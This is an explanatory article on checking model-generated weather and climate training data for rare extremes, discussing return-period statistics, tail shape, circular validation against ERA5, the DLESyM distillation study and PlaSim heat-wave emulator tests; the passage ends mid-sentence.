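# Validating model-generated training data where real examples of rare extremes are scarce

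## Rare extremes and the shortage of data to check against

Synthetic data come from a generative model rather than from measurement. Researchers use them where real data are private, costly or scarce, and in the study of extreme events the usual reason is scarcity. Dam engineers have to allow for rainfall heavier than any nearby gauge has recorded. A forecaster who wants to train a machine-learning model on severe heat waves may have only a handful of real examples. A generative model can simulate thousands of years of weather within days or weeks, and some scientists have begun to train other models on that output.

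Gu, Zhang and Wang (2025) write in *Beyond the Norm*, a survey of synthetic data for rare events, that data-driven methods need abundant examples and that extreme events are too rare to provide them. Synthetic extremes are useful because real ones are scarce, but the same scarcity leaves few real extremes to check them against.

### From the real record to the downstream model

Synthetic weather data come from a generative model that developers train on another dataset or simulation, called the parent. In weather and climate work, the parent is usually the output of a physical climate model or a reanalysis. The parent in turn represents the atmosphere, the ground truth, which scientists know only through limited and imperfect observations.

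A physical climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into grid cells and uses the equations of fluid flow and radiation to compute, in short time steps, how air, water and heat move between cells. It uses approximate formulas for clouds, turbulence and other processes smaller than a cell.

A reanalysis is a reconstruction of past weather. The best-known series comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose *Fact sheet* describes the method. A physical model makes a short forecast, the system blends it with the observations for that moment, and the next short forecast starts from the result. Where there are no observations, the model fills the gap. ERA5, the centre's fifth-generation reanalysis, covers 1940 to the present and is the most widely used, according to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). ECMWF's *Reanalysis* notes that developers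 around the world have trained weather models on ERA5. A successor, ERA6, is in production.

An emulator is a machine-learning model that imitates its parent model with much less computation. A typical weather emulator takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and returns the state some hours later. The user feeds the output back in repeatedly to simulate as many years as needed. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an emulator called ACE produced about 800 simulated years a day on a single graphics processor. Its successor, ACE2, ran about 130 times faster than the physical model it imitated. Much of the gain comes from using fewer variables, fewer vertical layers and longer time steps.

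Some emulators are diffusion models. Training gradually adds random noise to each example from the parent until nothing of the example remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at every step. To generate a new weather map, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different starting noise gives a different map. Gu and colleagues say these models train stably and produce detailed output, but need hundreds or thousands of steps per sample.

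The last link is the downstream model, which learns from the emulator's output. Errors can enter at any link, and those the emulator copies from its parent are inherited errors. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models, identifies surface precipitation and some climate trends as parts of ERA5 that observations constrain poorly. Beucler and colleagues observe that AI models represent the intensity of tropical cyclones poorly, in line with biases in the ERA5 data used to train them.

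Created errors are those that the emulator makes but its parent does not. One well-understood source is the training objective, which for many emulators is to minimise the average error at each point of the map. If a storm could arrive in either of two places, a sharp forecast in the wrong one is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a storm that didn't occur, so a forecast blurred across both places scores better. Beucler and colleagues explain that this can suppress extremes. Models that draw random samples avoid this problem, but Gu and colleagues find that two older families of them, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, often concentrate on typical cases and represent extremes poorly.

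The downstream model learns both the errors the emulator created and those it inherited from its parent model. Finding them takes two comparisons. Comparing the emulator with its parent can expose the errors it created but not those it inherited, because both models share them. Comparing it with independent observations can expose both kinds, but only for events that were observed.

### What a record can contain

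The return period of an event is the average time between events at least as extreme. *100 year flood*, a guide from the United States Geological Survey, stresses that this describes a probability, not a timetable. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a 1,000-year flood has a 0.1% chance, and either can happen two years in a row.

If the yearly chance is 1/T and years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in n years is

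1 − (1 − 1/T)ⁿ

Ventura County Public Works' *Frequently Asked Questions on Flood Statistics* (2007) gives a 39.5% chance that a flood-control project with a 50-year life will experience at least one 100-year flood. The same calculation for a 1-in-1,000-year event and a 40-year record gives 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%, so about 96 in 100 such records would contain no example of the event.

Ten thousand simulated years should contain about ten events of the kind expected once in 1,000 years, which is a great improvement on the real record but still a small sample. The count of rare independent events varies between runs by roughly the square root of its average, here about three, so one run estimates the frequency only to within about 30%. Around one run in twenty would contain fewer than five events or more than sixteen. Reducing the error in the frequency to 10% takes about 100 events, or 100,000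 simulated years.

That 30% covers only sampling error in the emulator's output. It doesn't show whether the emulator has the frequency right, or whether a synthetic sample can hold more information than the data behind it, a question particle physicists have examined. The real record is little help in checking the frequency. Suppose an emulator estimates that a certain rainfall occurs once in 1,000 years, but the true rate is once in 300. The chance that a 40-year record contains no such rainfall is 96% at the emulator's rate and about 87% at the true rate, so an empty record is likely in either case.

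Combining records from many places makes it more likely that the data include a rare extreme. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) describes one established version, in which engineers judge where else an observed storm could plausibly have struck. But one storm or heat wave covers many neighbouring stations, so a hundred stations provide far fewer than a hundred independent records.

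### The shape of the tail

Extreme value analysis tries to reach past the end of a record by fitting a distribution to its largest values. One common method keeps only the values above a high threshold u. Theory shows that, for a wide range of underlying distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x | X > u) ≈ [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

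The left side is the chance that a value exceeds x, given that it has already exceeded u. The scale σ sets how far excesses typically spread, and it depends on the threshold, whose choice is a difficulty of its own. The shape parameter ξ governs the far tail:

- If ξ is negative, the tail has a hard upper limit, at u − σ/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). There is no limit, but the probability falls away quickly.
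- If ξ is positive, there is no limit and the probability falls slowly. Such a tail is called heavy.

Paciorek and Cooley note that analysts often find heavy tails for precipitation and upper limits for temperature.

An invented example shows how much estimates of extreme rainfall depend on ξ. Suppose daily rainfall at a site exceeds 50 mm once a year on average, and σ is 20 mm. The daily amounts expected once in a given number of years are as follows.

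| Shape ξ | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (limit at 150 mm) | 87 mm | 110 mm | 125 mm | 134 mm |
| 0 | 96 mm | 142 mm | 188 mm | 234 mm |
| 0.2 | 108 mm | 201 mm | 348 mm | 581 mm |

The highest figure is about a quarter above the lowest at ten years and nearly three times the lowest at 1,000 years. An emulator with the wrong shape could therefore match a few decades of observations tolerably well and still be badly wrong at the levels that matter for a dam. The statistical fit is also sensitive to the shape. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) addresses this by fixing the shape at zero, which makes the estimates more stable but assumes a value for the quantity that most affects the far tail.

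### Resemblance, physics and usefulness

"Good" synthetic data may mean data that resemble the real distribution, obey known physics, or help the downstream model. A dataset can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

Gu and colleagues sort the tests in use into eight groups: similarity of distributions, dependence between variables, coverage of extremes, dependence among extremes, reconstruction of individual real examples, accuracy of magnitudes, visual diagnostics, and performance in a downstream task. All but the last concern resemblance to real data in some form, and most require real extremes to compare with. In practice, this leads to looser definitions of "extreme". A standard benchmark in their survey, built on US rainfall from 2010 to 2020, tests generators on the wettest one day in 20, whereas a 1-in-1,000-year day is one in 365,000.

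Some popular measures also have little power in the tail. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the real and the synthetic data. If a generator left out every day above the 99.9th percentile, the gap would be just 0.001. Detecting a gap that small at the usual 5% significance level would take nearly two million independent real days, or some 5,000 years of data. Gu and colleagues nonetheless consider the statistic well suited to extremes. Measures confined to values above a threshold are more sensitive, but they again require real values in that range.

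Synthetic data must also reproduce how variables behave together, not just match each one separately. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) lists tail behaviour and dependence between variables among the properties that realistic-looking samples may lack. Gu and colleagues cite a hazard generator by Alison Peard and Jim Hall that captured the general pattern of wind extremes across locations but underestimated how strongly the most extreme ones occur together. This is a serious fault for an insurer or a grid operator, whose main risk is damage in many places at once.

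A version of ACE2 shows that a model can reproduce realistic extremes and still violate physics. According to Beucler and colleagues, the developers trained it on simulated climates with present-day, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide. It then reproduced the extreme rainfall of a tripled-carbon-dioxide climate, which was not in its training data, better than a coarser version of the physical model did. But when the developers quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, the emulated atmosphere reached its new equilibrium within about 90 days, much faster than the ocean beneath it should have allowed, and broke the conservation of energy. Conversely, a dataset could contain only physically sound storms but show them three times as often as they should occur.

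Outside physics, generated data can be checked against operating rules instead of physical laws. *TailBooster* (2026), which generates flight records, filters them for validity and separately tests whether they resemble real ones. In the resemblance test, a classifier easily distinguished real extremes from those produced by a generator trained on all the data. Generators trained only on real extremes produced better extremes, but this approach requires enough real extremes to train on.

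Testing whether synthetic data is useful requires a different experiment. *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) trains a model on synthetic data and tests it on real data. Other researchers add synthetic extremes to a real training set and compare the model's performance before and after. Gu and colleagues list only two studies of rare events that used this kind of test, one on financial supervision and one on flood forecasting, and both reported improvement.

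Generated training data can be useful without resembling real data. A training set may deliberately contain far more extremes than occur in nature, and the downstream model may perform better as a result. A good downstream score also does not show that the generated data resembles real data in the far tail, because the real test set contains few or no rare events, and a model can improve on moderately severe cases while learning something false about the most severe ones.

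### Circular checks

A circular check is a test whose reference shares data, assumptions or errors with the thing under test, so agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In weather forecasting, for example, evaluators commonly score AI models against the dataset used to train them. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) scores the same forecasts against two different references. Some of the AI models had learned from the starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts. These models clearly beat ECMWF's physical model over mountains when scored against those starting states, but lost most of that advantage when scored against ERA5.

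Holding back some of the data only partly solves this problem. The models in *AIMIP Phase 1* are trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and tested on ERA5 data from 2015 to 2024. This test can reveal a model that has merely memorised its training years, but not an error that runs through the whole of ERA5. The test decade also has only about a 1% chance of containing a 1-in-1,000-year event at any one place.

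A second reference helps to the extent that it is independent. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeats its ERA5 evaluation with ECMWF's operational analyses and finds broadly consistent results. That is reassuring, but ERA5 is based on an earlier version of the same ECMWF model, so the two references may well share some errors. In *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting*, Dueben, Bauer and colleagues (2026) foresee generative models that learn from observations, reanalyses and free-running simulations together, and they expect the reliability of a signal from such a model to be almost impossible to quantify. Such training also uses up the sources that might have served as an independent reference.

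### References when observations run out

Paciorek and Cooley call the assessment of emulators for the most extreme events "by definition difficult or impossible". What researchers can do is choose among substitutes, each of which settles part of the matter:

- Real extremes withheld from training. These come closest to ground truth, but there are seldom more than a few, and if they come from the parent reanalysis they carry its errors.
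- Independent observations, such as weather stations and satellites. They can expose inherited errors wherever the instruments happened to be.
- A long physical simulation, which can contain many 1-in-1,000-year events. In a "perfect-model" experiment researchers treat the simulation as if it were the real world and test on the part they withheld. Success, in the words of Beucler and colleagues, establishes "fidelity to the reference, not to Earth".
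- An artificial distribution with a known tail. One benchmark in the survey by Gu and colleagues gives the generator 250 training samples of a heavy-tailed distribution and tests it on 10,000. The right answer is known exactly, though the distribution is far simpler than weather.
- Extreme value analysis of the real record. It yields an estimate at any return period, with an uncertainty that soon becomes too wide to rule much out.
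- Physical laws. Conservation of mass and energy applies to storms that nobody has ever seen, but it does not determine how often they come.
- Expert examination of single events. Paciorek and Cooley suggest studying the meteorology of the most extreme simulated cases, such as very heavy rain in southern Nevada, to judge whether a plausible mechanism lies behind them.

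## A forecast model trained on 11,000 emulated years

Forecasts of the weather three to six weeks ahead are only slightly better than predicting what is usual for the season. An emulator that advances six hours at a time needs more than a hundred steps to reach that range, and its errors build up along the way. *Long-Range Distillation* (Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that predicts the fourth week in a single step. Training such a model is difficult because forty years of reanalysis contain only about 520 separate four-week periods, which a large neural network can memorise instead of learning what they have in common.

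The group therefore trained the model on the output of an emulator, a procedure called distillation. They say nobody had previously improved real forecasts by training on a set of AI-generated data much larger than the observed record. They tested the model first in the emulator's own climate and then on real weather.

### From ERA5 to the training set

The emulator is DLESyM, the Deep Learning Earth System Model. *A Deep Learning Earth System Model for Efficient Simulation* (Cresswell-Clay, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two neural networks, one for the atmosphere and one for sea surface temperature, on a grid with cells about 110 km across. The atmosphere network computes the weather 6 and 12 hours ahead. After four simulated days, the ocean network updates the sea temperature in response, and the atmosphere network continues. The developers trained the networks to minimise only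 short-term errors, over one day for the atmosphere and eight days for the ocean. The coupled networks nevertheless ran for 1,000 simulated years with negligible drift.

Martin and colleagues used a slightly different version of the emulator. The original had nine atmospheric variables, one of them a satellite record of the heat radiation leaving the Earth. The release described in NVIDIA's *PhysicsNeMo Checkpoints* (2025) omits the satellite record and has eight variables, all from ERA5. The original paper's checks on the emulator's climate do not automatically apply to the new version.

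The researchers started 200 runs of 90 years each from ERA5 states dated between 2008 and 2016. Runs that began 16 days apart soon diverged and produced independent weather. The runs took four hours in total on 96 graphics processors. They saved daily averages and dropped the first two years of each run, when the simulation was still settling down.

They also discarded the runs that became unstable. The paper's text gives these as about 14%, which would leave 172 runs and some 15,100 years, but its table of settings lists 162 stable runs, a loss of 19%, which would leave about 14,300 years. The paper uses a round figure of 15,000. They used three quarters of the runs, about 11,000 years, for training and the rest for validation. Splitting by run instead of by date kept neighbouring days of the same simulation from being divided between the training and validation sets.

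The main downstream model is a diffusion model that takes daily averages from the last four days and generates a map of average conditions for days 25 to 31. Running it repeatedly with different starting noise gives an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty. The group trained separate models for day 7 and for a four-week average about three months ahead.

### The continuous ranked probability score

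A forecast for the fourth week has to be a range of possibilities, so it needs a score that takes the whole range into account. Martin and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − H(x − y)]² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be x or lower, and y is the temperature that occurred. The step function H is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. The score is in degrees, and lower is better. For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. If all the members agree, the score equals the absolute error.

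The table gives scores for three invented forecasts centred on 10 °C, two of them normal distributions with the standard deviation shown.

| Forecast | Score if 10 °C occurs | Score if 16 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 °C | 0 | 6.00 |
| 10 °C, standard deviation 2 °C | 0.47 | 4.87 |
| 10 °C, standard deviation 4 °C | 0.93 | 3.98 |

A wide forecast scores slightly worse than a narrow one on ordinary days and much better on surprising ones. Over many forecasts, a forecaster gets the best average score by stating probabilities that match the true ones.

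The study's baseline is a "probabilistic climatology", which treats the weather on the same calendar dates in 20 other years as a 20-member ensemble. To beat it, a forecast must contain information about the particular month beyond what is normal for the season.

### Testing within the emulator's climate

The perfect-model experiment used a DLESyM run withheld from training in place of the real atmosphere. The researchers picked more than 400 starting dates and added errors to the atmosphere and ocean states on each. They then ran forecasts from these flawed states and scored them against the withheld run's later states.

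The added errors were necessary because DLESyM is deterministic and would reproduce its own run perfectly from an exact starting state. The group increased the errors until DLESyM's seven-day forecasts of the withheld run were as inaccurate as ECMWF's seven-day forecasts of the real atmosphere. Because errors grow more slowly in AI models than in physical ones, the starting errors had to be about three times as large as ECMWF's six-hour forecast errors. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on a single tuned value, the size of the starting errors.

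The main result is that, for the average temperature in the fourth week, the model trained on 11,000 years had a CRPS 14% lower than the same model trained on 40 years. The 40-year model began to overfit early, with its error on the validation data rising while its error on the training data kept falling. The 11,000-year model showed no sign of overfitting.

The 11,000-year model beat the climatology baseline only marginally, so the 40-year model must have been more than 10% worse than climatology. Most of the 14% gain came from reducing overfitting. Over the oceans, the 11,000-year model scored 0.32 °C, against 0.34 °C for climatology. Over land, it scored 1.18 °C, slightly worse than climatology at 1.16 °C. DLESyM, run step by step from the same flawed starting states, did a little better in both, with 0.31 °C and 1.15 °C. Its small lead over climatology on land suggests there was little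 to learn there.

A larger dataset can help because it has more samples or because its samples are more varied. To separate these effects, Martin and colleagues trained another model on 40 years' worth of samples drawn at random from the 11,000 years. It did better than a model trained on 100 consecutive years, and only the models trained on 1,000 and 11,000 years did better still. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from diversity, and that the long runs contain states absent from a 40-year record.

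The evidence for diversity is good, with two qualifications. In this comparison, the researchers measured the diffusion model's training objective, which is its error in removing noise from withheld examples, and not its forecast skill. The 40-year record is also DLESyM output, not observations. Consecutive days resemble one another, while 14,600 days scattered over 11,000 years lie about nine months apart on average, so the scattered days naturally cover more of the emulator's climate. A test inside DLESyM can't show whether the additional states could occur on Earth, or how often.

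The same limit applies to the whole experiment because the withheld run shares every error that the emulator inherited or created in the training runs, so a downstream model scores better by reproducing those errors. For the four-week forecasts, only about 4.4 years of a single run stood in for reality, with about a 0.4% chance of containing a 1-in-1,000-year event at a given place. The group had thousands of withheld years that would have contained several such events at each place, but it used them to monitor training, not to score extremes.

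### Fine-tuning as a correction

DLESyM's climate differs from the real one, so a model trained only on its output learns the wrong statistics for real weather. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of more relevant data. Martin and colleagues fine-tuned the diffusion model on ERA5 from 1980 to 2016. They cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and held most of the network's parameters fixed so that the model would not memorise those 37 years.

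Fine-tuning can correct errors in the kinds of weather that appear often enough in the real data to learn from. If DLESyM makes Siberian Januaries too mild, 37 real Januaries are a reasonable basis for correcting that. They are almost no help with the far tail, because they probably include no 1-in-1,000-year event at any given place. For such events, the fine-tuned model either keeps what it learned from the emulator or changes as a side effect of adjustments to ordinary weather, and the fine-tuning data provide no way to tell whether that change is an improvement.

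The researchers then applied a second correction. For each date, they calculated the model's average error on the same calendar date in the previous 20 years and subtracted it from the forecast. They corrected ECMWF's forecasts the same way. Over land, ECMWF's ensemble would have scored 19.3% worse than climatology without the correction, but scored only 0.7% worse with it. The correction moves the whole ensemble up or down by one amount, so it can't fix a tail with the wrong shape.

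### The test on real weather

The real-world test covers 2018 to 2022. Each model forecast the average temperature of the fourth week, and the researchers checked the forecasts against ERA5. They compared the diffusion model with ECMWF's subseasonal ensemble, which consists of 50 runs of a physical model. To measure what the synthetic data contributed, they also trained the same diffusion model from scratch on ERA5 alone.

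They repeated the comparison with a much simpler downstream model, the linear inverse model. It describes the current departure from normal temperature as a mixture of K fixed spatial patterns and multiplies the K amounts by a matrix G to predict the amounts four weeks later. G has K² entries, so the data needed to estimate it grows quickly with K. Going from 50 patterns to 350 raises the number of entries from 2,500 to 122,500. ERA5 provides only a few thousand training pairs, many of them overlapping.

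The group fitted the matrix in three ways: on DLESyM output, on ERA5, and on both. The mixed version minimises

average squared error on ERA5 + λ‖G − G_DLESyM‖²

The second term pulls the matrix towards the one estimated from synthetic data, and λ sets the strength of the pull. The fitted matrix follows the real data for entries that ERA5 constrains well and stays close to the synthetic estimate for the rest. The version fitted to ERA5 alone performed best with 50 patterns and the mixed version with 350, so the synthetic data allowed a more detailed model.

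The scores below are percentage improvements in CRPS over climatology, averaged over all land and all ocean. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from climatology.

| Model | Training data | Land | Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble | None (physical model) | −0.7 | 10.9* |
| Diffusion model | ERA5 only | −6.8* | 2.8* |
| Diffusion model | Synthetic, then ERA5 | −2.9 | 6.1* |
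| Linear inverse model | Synthetic only | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Linear inverse model | ERA5 only | 2.2 | 2.8* |
| Linear inverse model | Synthetic and ERA5 | 2.5 | 7.4* |

For both kinds of model, adding synthetic data to ERA5 raised the score on land and at sea. This is the study's best evidence that the data are useful, because the forecasts were tested against outcomes from outside the emulator. The gain is clearest over the oceans, where temperatures change slowly and are more predictable. On land, the linear model gained only 0.3 percentage points, and the fine-tuned diffusion model still fell short of climatology. The asterisks mark significance relative to climatology, not to the same kind of model trained on ERA5 alone, so they don't show whether the gain from synthetic data is significant.

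The linear model trained on synthetic data alone was barely distinguishable from climatology. The very large synthetic dataset was less useful to it than 37 years of ERA5. Synthetic data helped only when combined with real data, by providing a first guess for relationships that the real record is too short to establish. The table has no version of the diffusion model without fine-tuning, so how much of its skill would remain without real data is unknown.

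Some of the improvement may have come from constraints that reduced overfitting, rather than from information in the synthetic data. The diffusion model trained from scratch could adjust all its parameters and overfitted, while the pre-trained one had most of them frozen. For the linear model fitted to ERA5, the only protection against overfitting was using fewer patterns. The mixed version was also pulled towards the synthetic matrix. Pulling the matrix towards zero instead is a standard way to limit overfitting without additional data, and comparing the mixed version with a model fitted that way would show how much of the gain depended on DLESyM's content.

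The choice of downstream model also affected how useful the generated data appeared. In early, informal experiments, Martin and colleagues trained a network to predict the probability that the temperature would fall in each fifth of its usual range. Pre-training on DLESyM output did not improve on training with ERA5 alone. The network trained on 11,000 DLESyM years even did worse on withheld DLESyM data than one trained on ERA5. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which they say gives a network too weak a signal when almost nothing is predictable. A test of downstream skill thus measures the data and the learning method together, so a poor result need not mean that the data are bad.

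The mixed linear model did significantly better than ECMWF over North America and Eurasia and worse over Central Africa and the tropical oceans. The authors say that their method is not yet a breakthrough in real forecasting. The linear model fitted to ERA5 alone also outscored the fine-tuned diffusion model on land, with no synthetic data and a tiny fraction of the computation.

### Where ERA5 enters

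ERA5 is the emulator's parent, the source of the fine-tuning data and the reference for the final scores. The years are as follows.

| Use of ERA5 | Years |
|---|---|
| Training DLESyM | 1980–2015 |
| Testing DLESyM | 2016–2017 |
| Evaluating DLESyM | 2018–2019 |
| Starting states for the 200 runs | 2008–2016 |
| Fine-tuning the diffusion model | 1980–2016 |
| Choosing settings for the linear models | 2016–2018 |
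| Climatology and bias correction | The 20 years before each forecast |
| Scoring the real-world forecasts | 2018–2022 |

None of the stated training periods overlaps the scoring period, so the models were not trained on the data used to score them. There are two smaller concerns, though neither is likely to account for the results. NVIDIA lists 2018–2019 as evaluation years for DLESyM, and if the developers used them to choose between versions of the emulator, the scoring years slightly influenced the training data. The year 2018 also appears in both the tuning period and the scoring period of the linear models, but Martin and colleagues state that the two do not overlap, so presumably one ends before the other begins.

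A short record leaves few years for training once some are set aside for testing. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-SUBS*, name the need to hold out several years for independent verification as one of the difficulties of subseasonal forecasting with AI.

ERA5 is not an independent reference even when the test years are separate from the training years, because the downstream model still gains from matching any error that runs through the whole reanalysis. ECMWF's ensemble, which was developed differently, is at a disadvantage in this comparison, though the bias correction removes the constant part of the difference. The problem is probably modest for weekly average temperature, because observations constrain it far better than they constrain rainfall. Scoring the forecasts again against weather stations would show how large the problem is.

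Testing a model on forecasts of future weather rules out any overlap between training and test years. Since 2025, ECMWF has run the AI Weather Quest, a competition in which teams submit weekly forecasts for the third and fourth weeks ahead. According to ECMWF's *NvidiaDistill*, Brenowitz and Martin entered the fine-tuned diffusion model, and ECMWF's data portal holds its forecasts from 13 November 2025 to 19 March 2026. ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* (2026) lists seven teams that beat climatology that winter, and theirs is not among them. But that ranking averages temperature, pressure and rainfall, and the files that ECMWF (2025) lists for the team's first week are for temperature only. If the team also submitted only temperature in later weeks, the model wasn't eligible for the ranking, and its absence is not evidence about its skill.

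The competition does show how little skill forecasts have three to four weeks ahead. In ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026), one team's slides give the centre's physical model a temperature score of 0.062 for the third week and 0.036 for the fourth, on a scale where 0 is climatology and 1 is perfect. In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) report that over the first six months the best purely data-driven entry significantly beat that model only on rainfall. The leading entry used machine learning to correct ECMWF's physical forecasts. Forecasts were again scored against ERA5, in its preliminary near-real-time version.

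### What the scores leave out

The study's 11,000 emulated years could in principle contain about eleven 1-in-1,000-year events at every place on Earth, but none of the headline scores would change noticeably if those events were wrong.

One reason is averaging over time. Three days at 12 °C above normal in an otherwise ordinary week raise the weekly average by only about 5 °C. The researchers saved the data as daily averages, which removed afternoon peaks before training started.

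The CRPS is a second reason. When a forecast distribution F differs from the true distribution G, the average score rises by

∫ [F(x) − G(x)]² dx

Leaving out everything above the 99.9th percentile barely changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, and it affects this score even less because the formula squares the gap. If temperatures follow a normal distribution, the omission worsens the average score by about 0.0005%, which is too little for a comparison over five years to detect. Versions of the score that give extra weight to high values need real extremes to compare against, and those are scarce.

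The best-performing model, the mixed linear model, takes the spread of its ensemble, including the hottest and coldest members, from the real record rather than from the emulator. Martin and colleagues built the ensembles of all the linear models by adding real departures from normal, taken from the previous 20 years of ERA5, to a single central forecast. The synthetic data could improve only that central forecast, so the model's high score is not evidence that DLESyM's tails are realistic.

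Cresswell-Clay and colleagues came closer to checking the tail when they examined tropical cyclones in the original emulator. They sorted storms in the western North Pacific into four classes by central pressure and compared 30 simulated years with 30 years of ERA5. The emulator's yearly storm counts matched ERA5 closely, and better than those of four leading physical climate models. One of the ten strongest simulated storms was as deep as a real super typhoon in ERA5, but its winds were weaker. The ERA5 years, 1985 to 2014, lie within the emulator's training period, and ERA5 itself represents the intensity of such storms poorly. The comparison shows that the emulator reproduced ERA5's storms over 30 years, which is impressive for a model trained on one-day errors, but it doesn't establish whether the strongest storms in 11,000 years are credible.

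The same paper reports one clear error that the emulator, DLESyM, created. Its El Niño events occur about every four years, as in reality, but are too weak. ERA5 contains the real events at full strength, so DLESyM did not inherit the error. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that changes the odds of drought, heat and heavy rain in many regions for months at a time, so weak events probably make the worst seasons in the synthetic record too mild. The perfect-model experiment could not detect the error, because the withheld run came from the same emulator.

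The effect is hard to isolate in the real-world test. Over the tropical oceans, pre-training raised the diffusion model's improvement over climatology only from 17.2% to 17.8%, compared with 24.0% for ECMWF. Adding synthetic data raised the linear model's improvement from 8.2% to 15.3%, so the data were useful even where the emulator is known to be deficient. *DLESyM-Ocean* (2026), a successor to the emulator with a more complete ocean, tracks historical El Niños in a simulation from 1994 to 2022. That simulation was supplied with atmospheric conditions, which made the task easier than generating El Niño in a free run, the kind used to produce training data.

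DLESyM also leaves out the effect of rising greenhouse gas concentrations, so all 11,000 years describe one unchanging climate, close to that of the training period. Even if the emulator were otherwise perfect, the return period of a heat wave in this dataset would be out of date for the 2020s.

The researchers discarded the runs that broke down, which is reasonable because a broken simulation is useless for training. But if the breakdowns came at a steady rate, there was one in every 400 to 600 simulated years, which is about as rare as the events for which anyone would want so long a dataset. Discarding these runs does no harm if they failed for numerical reasons unrelated to the weather. If they tended to fail when the simulated atmosphere entered an unusual but possible state, however, discarding them removed some of the rarest weather and left the tail of the distribution too thin. The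 dataset could also contain false extremes, because a run that nearly breaks down and then recovers is kept, along with its wild values. A simple first check would be to compare the last normal months of the discarded runs with the runs that survived.

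## Emulated heat waves against a very long physical simulation

DLESyM was trained on ERA5, which gains only one year of data each year, so no record of similar length exists to compare with DLESyM's 11,000 emulated years. Research groups in Chicago and Paris avoided this problem by training emulators on a physical climate model that needs so little computing that they could also run it for tens of thousands of years. They then compared the rarest heat waves in the physical simulation with those in the emulations.

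The model, PlaSim (the Planet Simulator), solves the equations of atmospheric motion, as larger climate models do, but on a grid of 64 by 128 cells, each about 300 km across at the equator, with ten vertical levels. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) used 8,000 years of PlaSim output and reports that it runs about 100 times as fast as the models in international climate assessments. In exchange, it uses cruder formulas for small-scale processes. In Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather*, the climate physicist Amaury Lancelin explains that PlaSim was chosen because it takes little computing power to run. Without a ground truth, he says, there is "no way to know whether we have made a garbage prediction".

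*Beyond the Unseen* (Wikner, Arcomano and colleagues, 2025) sets out a test that simulates 100,000 years of an unchanging climate, trains emulators on 100 of those years, and compares the emulators' return periods for extreme heat with the simulation's. A hundred years is close to the length of the ERA5 record. At any one place, the training years probably contain no 1-in-1,000-year event, while the full simulation should contain about 100. Because the training and reference years come from the same model with the same settings, any difference larger than sampling noise is an error created by the emulator.

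### Two emulators and 92,000 years

The groups presented results in April 2026. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) compared 92,000 PlaSim years withheld from training with 92,000 emulated years. They tested two network designs. One is based on Pangu-Weather, a forecasting model, and the other is a spherical Fourier neural operator (SFNO), which represents weather maps as sums of waves on a sphere.

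Both emulators remained stable and produced heat waves far hotter than any in their 100 training years. Their average weather maps for the 100 hottest yearly maxima over France also resembled PlaSim's. The return periods were less reliable. Wikner (2026) reports in a seminar abstract on the same experiment, *AI Climate Emulators for Predicting Extreme Weather Statistics*, that their accuracy varied with the region, the variable and the network design.

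Even a small fault can therefore make an emulator produce the right kind of heat wave at the wrong rate. The table below shows how often hypothetical emulators would produce heat waves that occur in the parent simulation once in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years. It assumes that the temperature of the hottest week of each summer follows a normal distribution.

| Fault in the emulator | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
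|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too low by 0.1 standard deviations | 12 | 130 | 1,400 | 15,000 |
| Standard deviation 10% too small | 13 | 210 | 3,400 | 56,000 |
| Mean too low by 0.33 standard deviations, standard deviation 10% too large | 14 | 130 | 1,100 | 8,600 |

An error in the spread has little effect at a return period of ten years but a large one at 10,000 years. In the last row, the two errors have opposite effects and cancel at about 2,000 years, so a test at that return period alone would detect neither.

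The groups appear to have released the 92,000-year comparison only as slides and abstracts, which give the direction of the errors and their likely causes but few numbers.

### Over-smooth fields and missing soil

The Pangu-based emulator consistently underestimated extremes, which Wikner and colleagues attribute to spectral bias. A weather map is a sum of waves of different lengths, and neural networks tend to learn the long waves, which describe broad patterns, sooner and better than the short ones. The resulting maps are too smooth, with lower peaks and shallower troughs. If the missing short waves account for 10% of the variance of a heat-wave index, its standard deviation is about 5% too small, and under the table's assumptions the emulator would produce a 1,000-year heat wave only about once every 1,800 years. France is only about three PlaSim cells across, so waves near the size of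 a cell can affect even a national average.

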